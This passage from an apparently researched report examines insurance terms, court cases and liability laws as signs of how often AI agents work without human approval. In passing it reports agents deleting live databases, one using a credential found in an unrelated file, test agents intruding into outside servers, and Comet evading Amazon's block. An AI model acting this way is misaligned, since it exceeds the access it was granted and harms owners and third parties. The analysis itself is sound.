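Without claims data, the insurer has to guess the probability. The premium should be $250,000 if the true rate is one in 10,000, but only $5,000 if it is one in 500,000. A year's experience with this customer would not establish the rate, because even at one in 50,000 there is about a 14% chance of no losses. Charging everyone $50,000 is also risky, because companies that know their agents are unreliable would buy the policy and careful ones would decline it, a problem called adverse selection.

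Car insurers use decades of claims to price risk. Trout and colleagues doubt that the same method can work for agents, because the length of task agents can complete doubles about every four months. Last year's claims would come from weaker agents doing different work. Many losses may also occur at the same time, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and a flaw in one model could affect thousands of customers. An insurer has to hold much more capital against simultaneous losses.

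An exclusion avoids all these problems and is easy to write, so it shows that an insurer finds a risk hard to price, not that it expects large losses.

### Silent cover

Cover is "silent" when a policy neither names AI nor excludes it, so the insurer may have to pay for AI losses it didn't account for when setting the premium. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover, mainly in policies for cyber losses, general liability, directors' liability and technology companies' errors.

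The figure deserves some caution because Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents and so benefits if companies worry about their existing policies. The estimate is also hard to check, because insurers that never asked about AI have no record of their exposure to it.

Silent cover does not reveal changes in supervision, because a company could stop approving its agents' actions halfway through the year without any change to its policy or premium. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but they suggest that many underwriters do not know how their customers use agents.

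Insurers had a similar problem after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when they faced cyber losses under policies that were not written with cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's responded by requiring clear wording in property reinsurance contracts by 2020, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Insurers are now writing explicit terms for AI too, and the law firm Fenwick finds that they exclude it more often than they cover it.

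### Verisk's standard exclusions

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. Three of them apply to commercial general liability, the policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

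The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model fits this definition, but so does a chatbot that drafts advertisements for a person to edit. The words "arising out of" widen the exclusion further. In Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a researcher explains that a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could find a later claim on that project excluded.

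The exclusions are optional, so their publication does not show that insurers use them. The best evidence of adoption comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance seller that searched filings with state regulators. According to Rosanes, it found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February.

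These numbers do not show how many insurers adopted the exclusions. Each record belongs to one state, so an insurer that filed two forms in 40 states could account for 80 records. The search also left out insurers that do not have to file their forms with the states. Some companies, including Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia Insurance and W. R. Berkley, wrote their own exclusions. Leung and colleagues judged that one of Berkley's forms would exclude 39 of the 55 kinds of AI threat they studied.

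A filing also doesn't show that an insurer has put the exclusion into customers' policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company helps underwriters assess AI risk, makes this point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected rapid adoption, but thought its extent might not be known until policies came up for renewal. This is another disclosure lag for forecasters, because the filing is public but usually only the customer and the broker see the renewed policy.

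### An agent with permission and no attacker

A company would more likely claim for a deleted database or leaked customer records on its cyber insurance than on its general liability policy. Cyber insurance pays for costs such as restoring systems and lost business.

In late August 2026, about a month after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing and adapting the wording of their cyber policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI, not adding exclusions. QBE was extending protection for some AI risks and confirmed that its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents that begin with AI, while Beazley was developing new cover. MSIG's head of cyber for North America expected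 insurers to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

Most cyber policies require a security event, such as a hacker or a dishonest employee gaining unauthorised access, but an agent can cause the same loss with access its owner gave it. In Claims Journal's example, a company lets an agent into its network to repair security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

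Whether insurance would cover the two database deletions could depend on the policy's wording. Replit's agent had access to Jason Lemkin's live database, so if a policy covered only unauthorised access, an insurer could argue that an authorised tool had malfunctioned. PocketOS might have a stronger claim because its agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, but an insurer could still dispute the claim because the token was valid.

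Some executives told Claims Journal that parts of the industry were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model causes losses at many organisations. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not treat as a cyber event. The customer would then need another policy, such as professional liability, or would bear the loss.

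Ordinary security measures do little to prevent such losses. Kenneally found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 (92%) of 357 publicly reported AI incidents. A password check can establish who is logged in, but not whether an agent's decision was sensible or within its authority. Her sample covers AI incidents of all kinds, so the share for agents alone may differ.

Policy wording on authorised agents would be better evidence about autonomy than Verisk's exclusions. When an employee approves an agent's action, the insurer can treat a mistake much like any other employee error. Whether the agent exceeded its authority matters most when nobody approved the action. If insurers start defining that authority in their standard policies, they probably expect customers to let agents act alone.

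### Policies that cover agents expressly

*Affirmative* cover is insurance that names a risk as covered. Several insurers and specialist agencies that write policies on insurers' behalf now sell it for AI.

| Seller | Cover | When it began | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A guarantee of an AI model's performance | 2018 | Pays if the model performs worse than promised |
| Armilla | AI liability | April 2025 | Limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
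| AIUC | Liability for AI agents | July 2025 | Limit of $50 million, with an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability | March 2026 | For small and medium-sized businesses |
| Cowbell | Cyber policy that names AI incidents | April 2026 | Limit of up to $10 million, for companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| Cowbell | Liability for AI agents | November 2026 | For small and medium-sized businesses |

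Most of these details come from Leung and colleagues' catalogue. Details of the first Cowbell policy come from the company's announcement (Cowbell, 2026), and those of the second from *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026). The limits are the most an insurer would pay, not the amount of insurance anyone has bought. Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much cover as even a $50 million limit provides.

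ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain insurance backed by AIUC's standard. The policy covers the actions of the voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use for support, sales and scheduling. To qualify, the agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. A voice agent on a phone call has to answer before anyone could approve its words, so the policy almost certainly covers unsupervised work. The policy also helps ElevenLabs sell its agents, so it may reflect customers' worries more than an insurer's confidence in the agents.

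The published conditions concern testing, and none requires a person to approve each action. But Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, before offering cover, ask whether an agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and how often people override it. An insurer could then charge more for an agent that works alone, or refuse to cover it.

The start-up Harbor plans to use software to monitor every agent a company runs and block harmful actions before they happen, and to insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This resembles auto mode in Claude Code, except that Harbor would lose money when its checks failed. If other insurers adopt this approach, companies could find it easier to stop approving agents' actions by hand.

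No insurer appears to have published figures for premiums or paid claims on agent policies. Trout and colleagues call the current AI products expensive but give no prices. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. Insurers may not have paid for these losses, and losses linked to AI can include fraud with faked video, which involves no agent.

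It is also unclear whether cover or exclusions are spreading faster. Leung and colleagues checked 26 policies and exclusions against their 55 threats. Where an insurer had taken a visible position, it offered cover in 53% of cases, excluded the threat in 20% and was silent in the rest. Kenneally concludes instead that exclusions are growing faster than cover. Both can be true because Leung and colleagues counted what insurers advertise, which gives a start-up's new policy as much weight as a standard form available to insurers across the country. Kenneally is more likely to be right about the typical business.

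### Did the exclusions lead or lag?

If insurers act on losses they expect, exclusions should appear before agents cause many claims. The dates seem to support this. ISO published its forms in July 2025, the same month that Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, so ISO must have begun drafting them earlier. The first known intrusion by an agent during a test came six months after the forms were published. Verisk also called generative AI an "emerging exposure", which suggests that it was looking ahead.

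But the forms came late, after chatbots and image generators had already led to disputes over false statements and copyright. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024, and Trout and colleagues present the exclusions partly as a response to such suits. One of the three general liability forms applies only to personal and advertising injury, which is more likely to result from publishing AI-generated text than from letting an agent run software. The exclusions therefore seem to have followed problems with AI-generated content, and came before most known agent losses largely because ISO defined generative AI so broadly. They would be a poor basis for predicting when agents will work unsupervised.

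The cyber revisions look more like a lagging indicator, since insurers were reviewing their wording soon after the intrusions became public. But the insurer AXA XL had already added generative AI to its cyber cover in October 2024, so not all the changes were a reaction to the intrusions.

Affirmative policies can appear early, because a new insurer may launch one to try to create a market. Munich Re was insuring the performance of AI models years before companies used language-model agents. A launch shows that an insurer expects demand, but only sales and renewals would show that the demand exists.

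### What would show routine unsupervised use

Exclusions, affirmative cover, prices and paid claims can change independently. An insurer can exclude AI before it has paid any AI claims, or sell agent cover for years at a price based mostly on guesswork.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More exclusions | Insurers do not want to carry AI risk on ordinary policies | They lack data, or are copying a standard form |
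| More affirmative policies | Insurers expect customers to want agent cover | Start-ups are testing a market |
| Lower premiums for the same agent work | Insurers have become more confident in agents | Insurers are competing for customers |
| Many paid claims for unapproved actions | Customers regularly use agents without supervision | A few careless customers account for most claims |

Paid claims would be the strongest evidence that agents work unsupervised. Before paying, an insurer has to establish what the agent did, what it was allowed to do and whether a person was involved, and few other sources would record supervision so carefully. One claim would show only that one agent was unsupervised, but a steady flow of claims from many ordinary businesses would strongly suggest that they routinely use agents this way. The number of insured companies would also have to be public, because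 a count of claims means little without it. Claims would still be a lagging indicator, because the loss, investigation and payment all come after a company decides to leave an agent unsupervised.

Premiums could give an earlier signal if insurers quoted separate prices for supervised and unsupervised agents. Suppose a policy costs $50,000 a year when employees approve each important action and $80,000 when they do not. A company would save money by dropping the approvals if they cost more than $30,000 a year in staff time. If the gap shrank to $5,000, many more companies would have reason to drop them. The smaller gap would also show that insurers, who pay for the losses, thought approvals prevented few of them. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security, so they could feasibly price supervision too.

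Changes in the overall premium are harder to interpret, because insurance could become cheaper if failures became rarer, even if customers supervised their agents as closely as before. AIUC estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025 while use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC considers the data too noisy for firm conclusions, and they cover AI systems of all kinds, not only agents. The worst losses appear to have grown over the same period.

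Insurers may eventually have much better information. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers share usage records with them, including whether checkpoints for human intervention work as designed. They also want regulators to collect the number of AI policies, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance. To help track agent autonomy, such reports would need to separate agents from other AI and record whether a person had approved the action that caused each loss.

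## Court cases: from Air Canada's chatbot to Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

Unlike an insurer, a judge has to wait for someone to sue, so court rulings should be among the last signs that agents work alone. The Air Canada dispute over a chatbot's wrong answer fits that expectation. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity is an exception, because Amazon sued within months of the shopping agent's launch, when few people were using agents to shop.

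### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

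Moffatt then claimed C$880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), decided on 14 February, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

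Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also cited terms in its contract with passengers but never supplied a copy, so the tribunal did not test whether a well-drafted clause could protect a company.

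The Air Canada decision offers little guidance on agents, though it is often the first one people cite on liability for AI. The chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt decided what to buy and paid for it. A misrepresentation claim requires that someone reasonably relied on a statement, which doesn't happen when an agent deletes a database. A court would instead have to decide what the agent had permission to do and who should have prevented the damage. Several parties may also be at fault, such as the customer, the agent's developer and the company whose system it changed, whereas Air Canada ran both the chatbot and the airline.

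The technology was also different. The conversation took place about three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. As a small-claims decision, the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Its lasting point is that a company can't avoid responsibility for its software by treating it as a separate party, which should apply at least as strongly to agents.

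### Amazon's claims against Perplexity

Perplexity launched Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant, on 9 July 2025. At first only customers paying $200 a month could use it, but it became free for everyone on 2 October. A user can ask the assistant to find a product on Amazon or buy it. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and return instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser exchanges all the data with Amazon.

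Amazon's objections to Perplexity began before Comet. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity was placing orders for customers in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It agreed to stop. In early August 2025, shortly after noticing Comet in its store, Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly. Perplexity refused and Amazon blocked it, but within 24 hours a new version of Comet got around the block. Amazon also complained that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, put customers' data at risk and might not choose the best price or delivery option. The letter gives only Amazon's side, and its lawyer wrote it in preparation for a lawsuit.

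Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco on 4 November 2025. It relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the chief American law against hacking, and on California's equivalent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

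The main dispute was whether a user could authorize an agent to access Amazon. Amazon argued that a customer's permission was not enough, because a store may decide which software accesses it. Perplexity replied that only its users had accessed Amazon. It also called the suit an attempt to suppress a rival product that weakened Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

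### The rulings so far

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues and requests a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial | |
| 9 March 2026 | District court rules on the request | Perplexity must keep its agents out of Amazon customers' accounts |
| By 17 March 2026 | Perplexity asks the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to step in | The court suspends the order before it takes effect |
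| 4 August 2026 | Ninth Circuit rules on the appeal | The court cancels the injunction and sends the case back |
| 10 September 2026 | Ninth Circuit considers a further request from Amazon | The court leaves the August ruling in place |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint | No final judgment |

In March, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that users' consent did not entitle a company to keep using Facebook's computers once Facebook had expressly refused. The staff time Amazon spent detecting and blocking Comet cost well over $5,000. Chesney also denied Perplexity's request that Amazon post a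 $1 billion bond as security against Perplexity's losses.

In its appeal brief of 1 April, Perplexity argued that Amazon was unlikely to win, that Chesney had let this one question decide all the others, and that Amazon should have had to post a bond (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026). At the hearing on 11 June, one appeal judge worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a law written decades before such tools existed (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

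The Ninth Circuit's August decision depended on who was accessing Amazon, a question that comes before whether the access was permitted. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The judges held that the assistant, however advanced, was a tool. Because the user's browser contacted Amazon, not Perplexity's servers, the user was the one accessing it. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had assumed that the defendant had accessed Facebook's servers. They were also reluctant to read a criminal law so broadly that ordinary people might commit a crime by using an AI browser.

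The judges found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon at all, so they did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a store's refusal. ZwillGen, another law firm, lists other questions the judges left open, including whether Amazon had proved its losses and whether a developer could be liable for its agent under tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

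The decision depends on how Perplexity built Comet, so it is less of a victory for agents than it first appears. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts a shop directly could produce a different result, and the most autonomous agents, which keep working after the user closes the laptop, often run this way. Ropes & Gray think the legal analysis may also shift if agents come to act with less direction from users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but thinks Perplexity may still lose on other grounds. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a developer who does enough to help its users could become the legally responsible party, and that nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

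### After the appeal

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges with a statement contradicted by evidence about its own servers. That evidence could matter a lot because the August ruling depended on which computers contacted Amazon.

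LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a data company, is a precedent for switching to contract law. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit decided that hiQ had not broken the hacking law by collecting public data from LinkedIn. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with an injunction and $500,000 in damages. A contract claim may be more awkward for Amazon because its Conditions of Use mainly bind its customers, whom few retailers would want to sue.

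Amazon has also continued to block agents without a court order. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that could shop for its users, and declined a request to leave Amazon out of it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse could not see users' passwords. The block came within weeks of the launch and became public the same night, so it gave forecasters a much faster signal than any ruling.

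None of this measures how much shopping agents do without supervision. A Comet user might watch every click or leave the room, and the appeal judges didn't have to decide which was typical. Chesney's order covered software that acts "autonomously or semi-autonomously", so it didn't distinguish between the two either.

### Losses that agents cause by themselves

Comet mostly did what its users wanted, and it was Amazon that objected. A suit over an agent that ignored its user's instructions would be more informative about autonomy, because the court would have to establish what the user had permitted and whether anyone was supervising the agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

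Losses like those at Replit and PocketOS could lead to such a suit, but victims may not bring one. PocketOS recovered its data with its hosting provider's help, which reduces the damages it could claim. The two companies that Anthropic reached after its agents' intrusions had not noticed them, and a company can't sue over an intrusion it doesn't know about. Companies can also settle privately, and the public may then never see the evidence. A lack of judgments is therefore poor evidence that agents cause few losses.

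### How the choice of date changes the lag

A legal dispute has at least four dates: the event, the filing, the first ruling and the decision on any appeal. The event can be hard to date when the conduct continues for months. The following table measures the time elapsed in both cases from several plausible starting points. The exact filing date in Moffatt is uncertain, but the tribunal's file number shows that it was in 2023.

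| Case | Starting point | Approximate time to filing | Approximate time to first ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | The chatbot's answer, 11 November 2022 | 2 to 14 months | 15 months |
| Moffatt | Air Canada admits the error, 8 February 2023 | Up to 11 months | 12 months |
| Amazon | Perplexity orders through its own accounts, November 2024 | 12 months | 16 months |
| Amazon | Comet launches, 9 July 2025 | 4 months | 8 months |
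| Amazon | Amazon contacts Perplexity about Comet, early August 2025 | 3 months | 7 months |

The appeal ruling in Amazon's case came five months after the first ruling. The lag in that one case ranges from three to 21 months, depending on the dates chosen.

The first ruling came 15 months after Moffatt's conversation and eight months after Comet's launch, but this doesn't show that courts became faster, because the rulings are of different kinds. The tribunal in Moffatt's case decided the whole claim, while Chesney made a temporary order based on who was likely to win, and the order never took effect. Amazon's case still had no final judgment in late September 2026, more than 14 months after Comet's launch, so the lag to any final decision will be longer than that. Leaving out unfinished cases would make the legal system look faster than it is, because the quick cases finish first.

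The filing is usually the most useful of these dates as a warning, because a complaint is normally public and describes what the agent allegedly did. The allegations are unproven then, but a forecaster who waited for proof in Amazon's case would have learned of Comet's shopping many months late.

### Laws written before the disputes

Legislators can set liability rules before anyone sues. California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law does not make them automatically liable. They can still argue that the AI was not the cause, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shared the blame.

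Air Canada tried a similar excuse in British Columbia, and it failed even though no special statute barred it, so AB 316 may change few results. The law probably matters most for unsupervised work, because a company can hardly blame the AI alone for an action its employee approved. It also gives companies a reason to think about liability before they remove a human check.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes further. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect, which should help people who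 have no access to an agent's records.

The directive covers fewer agent losses than this suggests. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A person whose agent wipes their family photographs might have a claim, but PocketOS would not, because it is a company. Nor would a traveller whose agent booked a useless flight, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. Even if an agent caused an injury in the directive's first week, the first decision would not come until about March 2028 if the case took as long as Moffatt's.

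Both laws were in place before courts had decided many cases about agents. They show that legislators expected disputes about AI, but they are almost useless for dating the growth of agent autonomy. AB 316 applies to chatbots as much as to agents, and the EU replaced a 1985 product liability law that needed updating for many kinds of software. The 1999 American act that recognised contracts between programs is a similarly poor guide to timing, because it came decades before AI agents made such contracts.

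### When law lags and when it comes first

Lawsuits come latest when an individual has to discover a loss, fail to get a refund and then find the time to sue. They come sooner when the claimant is a large company that can detect agents on its own systems and wants to stop them. Amazon sued four months after Comet's launch, when Visa and its partners had completed only hundreds of controlled agent purchases. The suit came after people had started using shopping agents but before their use was widespread. The March injunction could also have slowed their spread if it had taken effect, because Perplexity would have had to keep Comet out of customers' accounts at Amazon, the world's largest online shop.

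Suits over access are therefore an early sign that agents have begun to threaten someone's business. Judgments about who pays when an agent makes a mistake in an action nobody approved would be a late sign, and much better evidence of how people supervise agents.

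## The order in which the signposts appeared

The signs of unsupervised work appeared partly in the order one might expect, but incidents, insurance terms and contract terms often came earlier. In the expected order, AI companies first let agents work alone on internal projects, experienced customers choose to do the same, and developers then change their products' defaults to match. Incidents follow as use spreads. Insurers and the companies that write contracts respond to the losses, and judges finally decide who pays for them.

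### The dates side by side

The table lists the main signposts by event date. Its last column compares the timing of each one with the rise in unsupervised use in the same field. In programming, the earliest measured rise ran from August 2025 to January 2026. In AI research, the sharpest rise began in May 2026. Nobody has measured a rise in unsupervised use for shopping or for business generally, and agents were still rare in both in 2026, so every signpost in those two fields counts as coming before the rise.

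| Signpost | Event | Publication | Field | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO issues exclusions for generative AI | July 2025 | July 2025 | Business in general | Before |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | July 2025 | About a day later | Programming | Before |
| Anthropic's staff intervene less in Claude Code | August to December 2025 | 18 February 2026 | Programming | With |
| Customers' longest Claude Code turns nearly double | October 2025 to January 2026 | 18 February 2026 | Programming | With |
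| Amazon sues Perplexity | 4 November 2025 | Same day | Shopping | Before |
| First known intrusion by an agent under test | January 2026 | September 2026 | Tests of hacking ability | After: the tests already ran unsupervised |
| District court rules against Perplexity | 9 March 2026 | Same day | Shopping | Before |
| Auto mode becomes an option | 24 March 2026 | Same day | Programming | After |
| Google and Visa set rules for agent purchases | April 2026 | April 2026 | Shopping | Before |
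| An agent deletes PocketOS's database | 24 April 2026 | About a day later | Programming | After |
| Work led by Claude jumps from 3% to 12% | May 2026 | 17 September 2026 | AI research | With |
| Agents' runtime at OpenAI overtakes human working time | June 2026 | 6 September 2026 | AI research | With |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's servers | 11–13 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Tests of hacking ability | After: the tests already ran unsupervised |
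| Auto mode becomes the default | 14 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Programming | After for experienced users, before for new ones |
| Cyber insurers review their wording | By late August 2026 | Late August 2026 | Business in general | Before, but after the intrusions |

The earliest signposts by event date were an insurance form and a deleted database. Anthropic's staff and its heaviest customers then began letting agents work alone for longer, at about the same time. The first lawsuit and the first rules for purchases by agents came next, when few people used agents to shop. The jump in AI-led research, the changed default and the cyber insurers' review all fell between May and August 2026.

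The public saw these events in a different order. Internal use comes first in the expected sequence, but the figures showing its sharpest rise were among the last published. Customers could read about the new default nearly six weeks before outsiders learned of the May jump in work led by Claude. Earlier disclosures about internal use were no faster. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about how AI was changing their work, and published the results on 2 December. Forecasters who relied on public dates would have concluded that customers and insurers moved before AI companies did.

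### Where the record breaks the expected order

It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code more freedom before experienced customers did. The two groups did so in overlapping periods, and the staff may have started before the data begin. By February 2026, customers with hundreds of sessions were using full auto-approve in over 40% of them, while Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work. This comparison suggests that customers went first, but the figures measure different things, because someone can let an agent run freely on small tasks while still directing the project. The best evidence that staff went first is that nearly everyone at Anthropic was using auto mode before it became the default for customers.

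Experienced customers loosened their controls on the agent before the default changed. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The new default came two months later. Replit is an exception, because its agent had this freedom before the customer chose to grant it.

Incidents came before the default changed, not after it as expected. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database 13 months before auto mode became the default, and PocketOS lost its data 16 weeks before. The Replit loss also came before the measured rise in programming as a whole, so it was an early sign for the field, although it was a late one for the customer's own project.

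Insurance and contract signposts appeared out of the expected order most often. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber cover in October 2024, nine months before the Replit deletion, and ISO's exclusions and the payment rules also came early. Only the cyber insurers' review of August 2026 came in the expected order, soon after prominent incidents.

Judgments on agents' mistakes still come last, mainly because no court appears to have decided such a case by late 2026. Courts have ruled sooner on access, and the order against Perplexity came five months before both the changed default and the cyber insurers' review.

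The dates therefore support a shorter sequence. Experienced users leave agents to work alone before developers make that the default, and judgments about mistakes come after both. The terms an agent needs to act, such as payment rules, come before the activity they permit, while incidents have no fixed place in the sequence.

### Why some actors move early

The order depends partly on how easily each actor can reverse a decision. A programmer can switch Claude Code's mode with two keys and switch back a minute later. A developer that changes a default affects every new user at once, and a bad result could damage its reputation, so it has reason to wait for evidence. Anthropic tested auto mode for several months before changing the default, and gave large organisations longer to review the change than individual subscribers. Reversible decisions tend to come first in business cycles too.

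The actors also have different information. Developers can examine transcripts from many users, while customers see mainly their own results. Insurers learn mostly from claims, questionnaires and the news, and judges see only the evidence that the parties bring. We would therefore expect insurers to act late, and they do when they need evidence of how often agents fail. But they can write an exclusion without that evidence, so exclusions can appear before losses do.

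People agree on more rules in advance when mistakes are harder to undo. Payment companies wrote their rules early because mistaken payments are harder to reverse than bad code edits. Programmers can undo most bad edits and learn by trying, so they adopted auto-approve without first agreeing on much with anyone.

Incidents are hard to place in this order because they are unplanned. They become more likely as the number of agents grows, but the first can happen at almost any stage.

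This order applies where the law requires nothing beforehand. Programmers, for example, don't need a licence to let an agent run overnight. Where an operator needs a permit or insurance before it can start, the permit or insurance comes first, whatever insurers and officials think of the technology.

### A check against Waymo

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is a useful comparison because more of its signposts have already appeared. Its cars are agents in the broad sense and drive mostly unsupervised. Remote staff can help a stuck car, but nobody approves each turn.

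| Date | Step | Kind of sign |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | California requires $5 million of insurance, or an equivalent guarantee, before a company tests autonomous cars | Required insurance |
| October 2017 | Waymo runs cars with nobody at the wheel in Arizona, which requires no special permit | Internal testing |
| 30 October 2018 | Waymo receives California's first permit for tests without a driver | Permit |
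| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix | Public use |
| March 2022 | Waymo's employees begin driverless rides in San Francisco | Internal use |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge the public for driverless rides across San Francisco | Permit and public use |
| November 2025 | Waymo offers freeway rides to the public | Wider public use |
| 18 May 2026 | Waymo's cars drive into freeway construction zones | Incident |
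| June 2026 | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars | Restriction |
| 2026 | California adopts rules under which driverless cars can receive citations | Legal rule |
| 11 November 2026 | California bars Waymo from freeways | Restriction |

Insurance was expected near the end of the order, but in California it came first, a decade before the public could take a driverless ride in San Francisco. The early date is weak evidence of insurers' confidence, because the law set the amount and a company could meet the requirement by posting a bond or insuring itself.

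Permits also came first in California. Hawkins (2018) reported that the first one limited Waymo to Mountain View and four neighbouring communities, and that Waymo would need the state's permission to expand. Waymo had started a year earlier in Arizona without such a permit. The order therefore differed with state law, even though the company was the same and the technology much the same.

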